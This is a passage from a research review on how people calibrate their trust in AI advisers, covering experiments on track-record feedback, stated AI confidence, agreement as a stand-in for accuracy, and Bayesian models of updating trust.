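For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults on Prolific, some of whom played the adviser. The other advisers were GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. All decision-makers received feedback, and their adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. The fifth question came from the same pool of confidently answered questions, and the adviser was right on it for about half of the participants.

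A perfect record made the chatbot much more persuasive (90% persuaded, against 55% after a mixed record) but hardly helped the human advisers (51% against 45%, p = .50). Decision-makers whose advisers had perfect records thought the humans and the chatbot had made about equally few errors, but they rated the chatbot as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7).

The researchers suspect that the human advisers' arguments undermined their success. Many had to defend an answer without knowing why it was right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One adviser said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A user who hears that and then learns that the answer was correct may well conclude that the adviser got lucky. This is speculative, but if it is right, users judge advisers by their arguments as well as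 their outcomes, and a fluent chatbot would get more credit for each right answer.

### More or less reliance, but not better discrimination

These experiments mostly measure how much an adviser's record affects people's willingness to follow it. They give little reason to think that feedback helped people tell right advice from wrong. In Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded 82% of people on the fifth question when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that was not significant. After a perfect record, it persuaded 96% of the people it gave a wrong answer to. Students' accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

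The researchers had decided at random which answer the adviser defended on the fifth question, so its errors had no pattern that students could have learned from four outcomes, and they could only judge the argument itself.

People could distinguish right arguments from wrong ones when they knew the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its track record did not indicate whether it was right. Among people who had been 50% confident in their first answer, the chatbot was only about one percentage point more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. At 90% confidence, the estimated difference was 17 points. This ability is of limited use because participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

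What is more surprising is that people who resisted false arguments didn't hold them against the adviser. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among students without feedback, the chatbot won over 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question, students with the bad adviser followed it as readily as those with the good one. The researchers suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable until somebody confirms it. (Nor could students go by how often the adviser agreed with them, since it agreed exactly half the time whatever its record.)

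### How far the results carry over

The finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students at one American university, using a model that is no longer available. Experiment 4 used older participants and a newer model but gave every group feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and participants had all five conversations in one sitting. In Experiment 1, the conversations lasted little more than a minute each on average.

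The adviser's instructions are a bigger limitation. Ordinary chatbots usually try to give the right answer, and few are wrong four times out of four. They may also back down when a user objects, which gives the user a clue that the answer was wrong. Even when told to hold its position, the chatbot conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood and in 1 of the 1,467 in which it argued for the truth. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10. When the chatbot had to claim that the jar was half full on day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. GPT-5, which did not have to argue about that question, never conceded in 702 conversations, so users may not be able to rely on this clue in future.

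### Quiz teams with AI teammates

In a more natural setting, people can choose which chatbot to work with and when to ignore it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two trivia tournaments in which nine teams, of 23 experienced players in total, competed alongside 16 AI agents. Each team picked two agents before a game, knowing them only by nickname, and learned about them by watching them play.

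On some questions, the first player or agent to buzz answered for the whole team, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. In one match, an agent buzzed after hearing about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team had the agent muted immediately. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting, and Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Still, 73% of the muting came later than was ideal in hindsight.

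Muting concerns only whether to let an agent act. On other questions, teams had to judge individual answers. They first agreed on their own answer, then saw their two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. An agent picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. When the two agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

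This is the best sign in this literature that people who see outcomes can learn to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. It is weak evidence for an effect of feedback, though, because every team saw results, the questions had a different theme in each game, and weaker teams dropped out before the final rounds. Teams may also have learned which agents were good in general rather than which explanations to believe. Their choices of agents roughly matched the agents' performance, at least in the in-person tournament.

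### Learning from known answers without a debate

People also adjust too little to a generative AI's record when it doesn't argue its case. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants predicted each result, saw whether the tool had succeeded, and got a summary of its error rate. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

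The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. If the tool kept succeeding at the rates participants had seen, using it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 on average. So bids fell by six cents when the value fell by 20 cents. Some caution was sensible, because ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write their own requests. But a chatbot's arguments clearly aren't the only reason people respond weakly to a track record. Whether the errors occurred on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

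That last result points to another difficulty. People use chatbots for all kinds of tasks, and being right about physics is weak evidence of being right about tax law. In the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they didn't. Users who expect this may apply the lesson of each outcome far too widely.

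### What argument adds to the problem

When an adviser argues its case, people often become more willing to follow its advice, whether it is right or wrong. If good arguments mostly accompanied right answers, they should make it easier to learn when to trust the adviser, because users could judge the argument as well as the adviser's record and their own view of the case. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of a language model that was right 75% of the time. Those who saw its arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376) than those who saw none (0.329; lower is better), so their confidence matched the truth less well.

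*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to persuade. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Calculated from these averages, d′ was slightly lower with Claude (1.31 against 1.42), and the criterion c was further towards following the advice (−0.55 against −0.33).

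Results from the same quiz are more hopeful. Over ten questions, people's compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, and did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After cases in which quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their overall compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model once they had caught it arguing for a wrong answer. The same drop did not appear with human persuaders, as it should have if these people were just harder to persuade. Unlike these quiz takers, the students who resisted GPT-4.5 went on trusting it.

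Outcomes could also teach people which arguments to believe, if they looked back at the argument after learning the answer. The quiz players seem to have had plenty left to learn about this. Gor and colleagues found that players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the wording of the question, although coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were better signs that the agent was right. Players also tended to choose explanations that cited specific clues from the question, and these did tend to be correct.

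Finally, a wrong answer alone doesn't show why an adviser was wrong. Students in Experiment 1 who had received four false answers rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). An adviser that makes honest mistakes in physics may still be worth consulting on history, but one that intends to mislead isn't worth consulting on anything.

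## How does trust change from one case to the next?

People who see outcomes adjust their trust in an AI to its record, but often by less than the record seems to justify. To measure this gap, researchers need a standard for how much one right or wrong answer should change a person's trust.

### Counting successes and errors

Suppose a loan officer believes that an AI is right 80% of the time. How far an error should lower that figure depends on how sure she is of it. Bayesian statistics expresses her certainty as a number of imaginary past cases. If her belief is worth 10 observations, she reasons as if she had already seen the AI be right 8 times and wrong twice, and she adds each new outcome to the tally:

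estimate = (prior mean × prior weight + successes) ÷ (prior weight + successes + errors)

One error lowers her estimate by 7.3 percentage points, to 8 ÷ 11 = 0.727, while one success would have raised it by only 1.8 points, to 9 ÷ 11 = 0.818.

It is reasonable for an error to change the loan officer's trust more than a success does, because she expected the AI to be right and so learns more from an error. If the AI really is right 80% of the time, the changes balance out in the long run. It averages four successes for every error, and four successes and one error bring her back to exactly 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8. For a sceptic who starts at 30% with the same weight, a success adds 6.4 points and an error takes away only 2.7.

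The weight of the prior belief matters just as much. If the loan officer's 80% were worth 100 observations, one error would lower it to 79.2%, but if it were worth only two, the same error would lower it to 53.3%. So a drop of 27 points can be reasonable for someone who hardly knows the system, while a drop of five can be too much for someone who has used it for years. Researchers who study algorithm aversion often claim that people overreact to an algorithm's mistakes, but this is hard to judge without knowing what people believed beforehand and how firmly.

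The same rule can be written as a correction to the old estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. For the loan officer, the learning rate is 1/11 after the first case, 1/12 after the second, and so on. Each new case changes her trust less because she already has more evidence. Many psychological models keep the learning rate constant instead, which gives recent cases more influence than old ones.

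Counting assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right in every case, so even someone who counts perfectly gets the same number for every recommendation.

### Learning what the AI's confidence is worth

To decide which recommendations to trust, a user needs some clue that varies from case to case. Many AIs provide one by stating their confidence, but an AI that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often than that. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied whether people can learn from outcomes how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy.

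Their model first describes how a person turns the stated confidence, c, into a perceived accuracy, v:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The logarithms put both percentages on a scale where 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. Baseline trust, b, determines how accurate the person thinks the AI is when it reports 50% confidence, and w is the person's sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 thinks the AI is as accurate as its stated confidence, someone with w = 0 ignores that confidence, and someone with a negative w believes the AI less the higher its stated confidence.

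After the person learns whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0), both numbers change in proportion to the prediction error:

- new b = b + α_b × (g − v)
- new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning. The α's are learning rates, which Li and Steyvers estimated separately for right and wrong answers.

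Participants began with estimated averages of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI reports 90% confidence, which is 2.2 in log-odds, a person with these values arrives at 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2 = 2.12, a perceived accuracy of 89%. If the AI is wrong, the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. The learning rates after errors by an overconfident AI were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19 and w falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.59. If the AI is right, the prediction error is only 0.11. The learning rates for successes were 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w, so b rises to 0.63 and w to 0.82.

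The table shows what this person would then think of the AI's next answer.

| Confidence of the next answer | Perceived accuracy before | After the error | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 92% |

The error lowers trust in both confident and unconfident answers. The success raises trust in confident answers but lowers it in unconfident ones, because the person has learned to take the AI's confidence more seriously. If trust depended only on a count of successes, a success could not lower it.

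### Four kinds of confidence signal

Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people, who each judged 50 AI answers. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI thought was most common and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was correct and found out immediately. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the only useful information was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time, so always calling it correct would have scored 50%.

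The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four AI confidence signals. With the standard signal, the AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. With the overconfident signal, it was usually right only above 75%, and with the underconfident signal, it was usually right above 25%. The reversed signal was high when the AI was wrong and low when it was right.

| Signal | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
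|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People got much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. With the standard signal, they judged 90% of its right answers correct, up from 72%, and 18% of its wrong answers correct, down from 48%. The d′ calculated from these averages rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. With the reversed signal, d′ rose from about −0.4 to 1.0.

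The experiment has no control group because everyone received feedback. But people probably could not have reversed their reading of the confidence scores without feedback, since the dots gave them no useful information and nobody told them how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The result is therefore better evidence that outcomes can improve discrimination than anything in the speed-dating or quality-control experiments.

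This evidence also comes from an unusually easy case. Someone who used the signal perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and few real confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones so well. More importantly, participants only judged whether the AI was correct. They made no decision of their own about the dots, so they had no first answer to defend and no need to work out whether they or the AI were the better judge. The students who kept overriding a quality-control aid that was more accurate than they were had trouble working that out.

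Many people didn't learn to use the reversed signal. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials as a non-learner. This cutoff is rough, since about one person in eight would score above it by guessing. With the reversed signal, 44% were non-learners, compared with under 15% with each of the other signals. By the end, the learners' average sensitivity to the AI's confidence was −2.15, so they were treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong. The non-learners' average was 0.01. They may have learned that high confidence didn't mean the AI was right, but not that it meant the AI was wrong. An average near zero could also come from people who erred in different directions.

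Whether people learned more from errors or successes depended on whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. With the overconfident AI, people updated their baseline trust at a rate of 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a success. With the underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 after an error and 0.51 after a success. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to whichever outcome reveals more about the AI. These rates come from a model that matched 75% of individual judgements, so they are less certain than the accuracy figures.

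In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong predictions reduced trust over many later interactions. Some of this persistence is reasonable under the counting rule. Five errors in a row would take the loan officer from 80% to 53%, and she would need 20 straight successes to return to 80%. When the AI was confidently wrong about only one type of input, people lost trust in it for that type, so they were evidently judging its reliability separately for different types of input.

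### What people carry over to a new task

Separate tallies would be useful for general-purpose assistants, which may be good at one job and poor at the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use the same simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

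Each task had 10 cases, for 7,200 in all. In each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, along with their own if they had given one, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried some of their trust from one task to the next. For every 10 points more that they trusted the AI at the end of one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next, or about 4 points in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since the assistant was the same throughout, and someone who has just watched it get most of its grammar checks wrong has some reason to question how well it will do on other tasks.

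Part of the link between the two ratings could also come from some people giving higher ratings than others whatever they have seen. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each task with expectations about 8 points higher. Biswas and colleagues allowed for differences between people in their analysis. They also found that the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's expectations for the next, which personality can't explain because the order of the tasks was random. Accuracy added nothing to the prediction once the analysis included people's beliefs at the end of the earlier task, so people seem to have carried over their impression of how the AI had done.

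### Half a step at a time

The experiment also set a separate standard for each person's updating. Before each task, participants said how accurate they expected the AI to be, and how that estimate would change if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who says 80, 82 and 73 has a belief as strong as one based on about 10 observations, and the counting rule then determines how much each outcome should change the estimate.

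Participants' ratings moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the Bayesian step). After an error, the loan officer would have lowered the AI's rating from 80% to about 76%, rather than to 73%.

With self-confidence held constant, a 10-point higher belief in the AI was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer next. Ten points more self-confidence was associated with about 14% lower odds. The two effects are fairly similar in size, although Biswas and colleagues call beliefs about the AI the main driver of reliance. Both are small for a single case. If the relationship is causal, the four-point drop in belief after an AI error would lower the odds of using the AI next time by about 7%, so it would take quite a few errors to change most users' behaviour.

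### Most reports did not move

The average update was about half a Bayesian step because most belief reports did not change after feedback and the rest changed a good deal. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers' reanalysis of their data, found that 67.3% of reports did not change at all and 76.4% changed by less than five points. Among the reports that did change, the average change was 0.95 of the Bayesian step.

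Excluding unchanged reports necessarily raises the average, as Biswas and colleagues point out, so the higher average doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. An unchanged report also doesn't show that the person learned nothing.

Suppose someone follows the counting rule exactly, starting from 80% with a weight of 10, but rounds every rating they report to the nearest 10. Four successes in a row raise their actual estimate to 81.8%, 83.3%, 84.6% and 85.7%, but they report 80, 80, 80 and 90. The first three reports stay the same while the estimate rises, and the fourth jumps by 10 points when the estimate has risen by only 1.1. A researcher who looked only at the fourth report would think this person had greatly overreacted.

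Participants may also have grown tired of adjusting a slider 30 times, or seen no point in correcting it by two points. Reports changed most often in the first three cases of a task (36–37% did) and less often later (about 29–33%). The decline fits fatigue, but also the counting rule, in which later cases matter less.

Other findings suggest that some people did fail to learn. Participants whose reports never changed in all 30 cases began and ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, on average, while everyone else got to within 21 points. The outcomes they saw also differed from their expectations as much as other participants' did. Even so, some may have changed their minds about the AI without reporting it.

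The best way to tell whether feedback has failed when trust ratings stay flat would be to check whether people with flat ratings still used the AI less after errors and more after successes. Biswas and colleagues did not analyse belief reports and reliance together in this way. Until someone does, flat ratings are weak evidence that feedback has failed. Holland and colleagues' participants, for example, changed their reliance slightly while their trust ratings stayed flat.

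People were more likely to change their reported trust the further the outcome was from what they expected. They were also slightly more likely to change it after the AI was wrong than after an equally surprising success. This might mean that errors make more of an impression, but people who already rate an AI near 100 also have little room to raise their rating.

### Surprise, and what the AI did for the user

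In both models, the same outcome can affect two users very differently. An error gives someone who expects the AI to be right 90% of the time a prediction error of −0.9, and someone who expects 30% a prediction error of only −0.3. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (Cooper, Lim and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this idea from a task closer to real advice, in which a large online sample looked for deepfakes with an AI's help. The study used a computational model and found that people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on a level of trust that changed over time, based on what they expected the AI to be capable of. Whether people saw the advice at once or only after forming their own view made no difference to their performance.

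Praising an AI too highly at the start can therefore make users lose more trust when it first makes errors. Users with low expectations may give little weight to errors that ought to confirm their doubts, because those errors don't surprise them.

Neither model includes the user's own skill at the task. People do seem to take it into account, since Ahn and colleagues' participants relied less on the next piece of advice after the last one had made their estimates worse. An error that the user catches doesn't worsen their estimate, and may even make them more willing to consult the AI, since they now know they can catch its mistakes. A model of trust for people who make their own decisions would need a running estimate of the user's accuracy as well as the AI's.

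### From a trust rating to the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust and reliance across 30 problems. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice and stated confidence, then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Sixty laypeople answered science questions, half with an AI whose confidence was accurate and half with an overconfident one. Twenty doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

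The higher a person's last trust rating, the more often they switched to the AI's answer on the next problem where the two initially disagreed (correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups, with cases pooled by rating). Higher trust also went with more overreliance (0.50 to 0.78) and less underreliance (−0.74 to −0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

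Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high and very low trust as biases that cloud people's judgement. The figures fit a simpler explanation, in which trust changes how willing people are to follow the AI but not how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because each compares at most 11 averages, one per trust rating, and averaging hides most of the variation between individual decisions. The averages pool different people, so someone who rates every AI 9 out of 10 and takes all its advice adds to the correlation even if their trust never changes. The study therefore shows that a trust rating helps predict the next decision, but not how much of this is due to the outcome the person has just seen.

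The researchers then used the ratings to decide when the AI should add an explanation. When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when it rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. In low-trust cases, underreliance fell by 13–31% and final accuracy rose by 10–19%. In high-trust cases, overreliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20%.

People also seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason added the rates of overreliance and underreliance, and the total fell by 9–38% with the supporting reasons and by 19–36% with the counter-arguments. If people had only become more or less willing to follow the AI, they would mostly have traded one kind of mistake for the other. The total falls only if the gap widens between the share of right advice people accept and the share of wrong advice they accept.

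The reasons may not fully explain the improvement, because people who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause alone reduced mistakes when people's trust was high. Falsely telling people with low trust that "the AI is thinking" did not help.

Showing the reasons every time worked less well than showing them only when trust was high or low, and it sometimes made decisions worse. To time the reasons this way, a working system would need an estimate of its user's trust at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately from the course of the interaction, so they had to ask people after every case.

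## What do people go by when they are never told whether the AI was right?

Many users of AI advice never learn whether it was right, or learn only much later, so they can't use the outcome of each case to update their trust. An investor may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and a university never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. These users still form an opinion of the AI by using their own judgement and seeing whether it gave the answer they would have given.

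### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement this way. Their three experiments were run before chatbots became common, and their model gave only a yes or no. In the first, 301 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at 30 speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They answered before and after seeing the model's prediction and never saw an outcome.

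In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 dates and had mostly given the same answer on each. Lu and Yin scripted three models that matched this majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, and made each model right on exactly 14. People had felt unsure about the last ten dates. All three models made identical predictions on these, so differences in reliance had to come from the earlier agreement.

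People relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. When their first answer differed from the model's, those who had seen the most agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation (p = .004). They also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable. Reliance rose whether the model's prediction was right or wrong, so agreement did not help people tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

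It also led them to favour the model that could teach them least. Most people were wrong on six of the first 20 dates. The model that always agreed repeated all six mistakes, while the one that agreed least gave the right answer on all six. (It made its own six mistakes on dates that people got right.)

### When agreement is a good guide

Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on two-option cases, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

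agreement = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A user who judges accuracy by agreement will think this excellent AI is right 58% of the time. The table shows how often other pairs would agree.

| | User right 60% of the time | User right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 90%, unrelated errors | 58% | 82% |
| AI right 60%, unrelated errors | 52% | 58% |
| AI that makes exactly the user's mistakes | 100% | 100% |

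A 30-point difference in the AI's accuracy changes the weaker user's rate of agreement with it by only six points, but the stronger user's by 24. So agreement works best for people who are already good at the task and need the AI least. A user whose own answers are no better than guesses will agree with any AI half the time, however accurate it is.

In principle, users who knew their own accuracy could correct for this. If they are right 60% of the time and agree with the AI 58% of the time, they can infer that the AI is right 90% of the time. But agreement changes so little with the AI's accuracy that they would need roughly 2,300 cases to estimate that accuracy to within ten points, compared with about 35 if they were told the outcomes. Users who wrongly believed they were right 90% of the time would infer from the same 58% agreement that the AI was right only 60% of the time.

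The last row of the table is the more dangerous one. An AI that makes exactly the user's mistakes looks perfect to a user who judges it by agreement, even though it adds nothing. An AI that is right 90% of the time looks worse, because it can agree with a user who is right 60% of the time in at most 70% of cases.

### How people learn about advisers without feedback

Research on advice-taking suggests that people can learn something even when they are never told whether the advice was right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) asked 46 people which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, and adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. After each first answer, one of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a voice, gave an opinion. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two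 60%, and their errors were independent of the participant's. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

Participants rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, and those advisers had more influence on participants' confidence in their answers. Neither effect differed reliably between people with and without feedback. Within the group without feedback, accuracy affected the advisers' influence, but its effect on the ratings fell just short of significance (p = .07). With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback. Still, over about 100 encounters with each adviser, people without feedback evidently noticed a real difference in accuracy, although by the formula above they would have agreed with the better advisers only about 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the worse ones.

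Pescetelli and Yeung think people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, giving more weight to the cases where they are confident. If someone is certain of an answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong. If they are guessing, a disagreement is weak evidence about the adviser. Suppose the user who is right 60% of the time feels sure about a quarter of cases, gets 90% of those right, and guesses on the rest. On the sure cases, they will agree with the 90% AI 82% of the time and with the 60% AI 58% of the time, as the stronger user in the table does. If they ignore the cases in which they are guessing, the gap between their agreement rates with the two AIs grows from six points to 24.

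This depends on people being right when they feel sure, and often they aren't. It also couldn't have helped the students who argued with a chatbot and got no feedback, because the chatbot agreed with half of their confident answers regardless of how often it was right.

### Advisers who share the user's mistakes

In a second experiment with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser agreed with the participant about 80% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, because it tended to agree with the participant's errors. Another was right 80% of the time and agreed 60% of the time.

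Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent and showed no sign of rating accurate advisers higher. Advisers who agreed with them also influenced their decisions more, but so did accurate advisers, to a lesser extent (p = .05). With feedback, ratings followed accuracy closely, yet participants still preferred advisers who agreed with them, even when the advisers were equally accurate. Feedback therefore increased the effect of accuracy on ratings, but the experiment did not show that it reduced the effect of agreement (p = .17).

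The third experiment, which analyzed 48 people, tested the role of confidence. Three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but the first agreed more when participants felt sure, the second agreed more when they felt unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on confidence. Without feedback, people gave the first adviser the highest ratings, although its lead was significant only over the third. With feedback, they rated the first adviser lowest and preferred the second. That preference makes sense, since support for a right answer is more useful to someone who doubts it.

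Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups whose members advised one another and updated their trust. When members had different biases, they came to trust those who shared their own, but only without feedback. Similarly, someone who chooses between AI models by how sensible their answers seem could end up with the one that shares their blind spots.

Lu and Yin's third experiment suggests that confidence matters with a machine-learning model too, though the effect was less consistent. Participants never saw outcomes. The researchers kept the amount of agreement with the model roughly constant and varied whether people were sure about the cases where they agreed and the cases where they disagreed. Disagreement on cases people were sure about reduced reliance by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but only among people who had also been sure when they agreed. Those who had mostly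 been unsure when they agreed rated both the model and themselves as less accurate, and reliance across the groups followed the gap between those two ratings.

Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own ability may ignore a warning sign. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in their other experiments. The four groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 people who had agreed with it on at most 8 of the 12 initial cases. Excluding people for what they did during an experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment.

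### Once people learn the AI's overall accuracy

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people made the same 30 predictions, but after the first 20 they learned how accurate the model had been on them. The model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time and had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the dates. People then relied more on the more accurate model, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations, and its earlier agreement with the majority no longer had a significant overall effect.

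If anything, people who learned that the model was right 80% of the time relied on it slightly more when it had often disagreed with them, though this difference was not significant (p = .17). Lu and Yin suggest that these people had learned something about their own accuracy, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the model was right on 16 of 20 dates and agreed with someone on ten. On each of the other ten, exactly one of them was right. Even if all four of the model's errors were among those ten, the person was right on only 14 dates, fewer than the model's 16. Someone who had agreed with the model on 16 dates could have been right on all 20.

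An overall accuracy figure can be imprecise. A model that is right on 16 of 20 cases could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere between about 60% and 90%. Lu and Yin also point out that people who go by the figure alone ignore what they could have learned from their agreement with the model.

### A later test with weaker effects

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much less. (Homophily is the tendency to favour those who are similar to oneself.) Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years, first alone and then after seeing a model's estimated probability. In the first 15 cases, the researchers made the model match the participant's prediction on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. They did this without faking predictions, by switching between two real models that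 were about equally accurate overall but gave opposite answers on those cases. Half of the participants saw outcomes during this phase, and none did during the next 15 cases.

Earlier agreement with the model hardly changed how much people relied on it in the second phase. Reliance seemed to rise slightly between one match and five, but only without feedback, and it rose no further at nine. Agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions when they got no feedback. Those with five matches rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those with one match (p < .01), and nine matches added perhaps another 0.17. With feedback, Fogliato and colleagues detected no such effect. Participants' predictions on the hard cases were right only 45% of the time, so agreement made people more confident in what were essentially guesses.

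The researchers suspect that similarity may matter less with algorithms than with people. A simpler possibility is that their study varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, whereas Lu and Yin varied it on cases where people were sure. If people weight agreement by confidence, agreement on unsure cases should have little effect on their opinion of the model. The study may also have been too small to detect modest effects, since it spread 493 people over 18 conditions after excluding 369 who failed attention checks.

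Participants who saw outcomes relied on the model less afterwards. For example, among people with one match, 66% of final predictions agreed with the model's with feedback, compared with 76% without. This is the opposite of what Ahn and colleagues found with speed dating. But the two models contradicted each other on the ten hard cases, so whichever one a participant saw was probably right only about half the time, and feedback would have shown that.

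### When the advice gets worse unannounced

Peters and Scharlau tested whether people notice when an AI becomes less accurate. Their simulated AI was right about 90% of the time for 72 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24, and then 90% again for the last 72. Some participants sorted geometric forms, and others told real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those sorting forms learned after each practice trial whether they had been right, but the paper describes no feedback for either group during the 216 images with advice.

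Participants rated their trust five times. The third rating came at the end of the decline, just after the AI had been wrong more often than right. The paper's abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell after the decline, but its results section and conclusion report the reverse. The paper's statistical model has a positive coefficient for trust at the third rating compared with the first two, which means a rise. Peters's *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, a conference abstract on what appears to be the same study, also reports a rise. So trust probably rose slightly while the advice was getting worse.

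Participants should have been able to notice that the AI was less accurate from how often they disagreed with it. Working alone on the same images at least a day earlier, they had been right about two thirds of the time. Their own judgement would therefore have matched the AI's on about 15 of 24 images when it was right 90% of the time, and on about 12 when it was right 45% of the time. But in the session with advice, they saw the AI's answer together with the image and didn't give their own first, and they probably couldn't remember most of their 216 earlier answers. Someone who looks at a face already labelled "fake" may find something fake about it, and then the AI seems to agree with them. Agreement is evidence of an adviser's accuracy only if users form their own view independently of the advice.

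## What happens when feedback comes late or the AI seldom errs?

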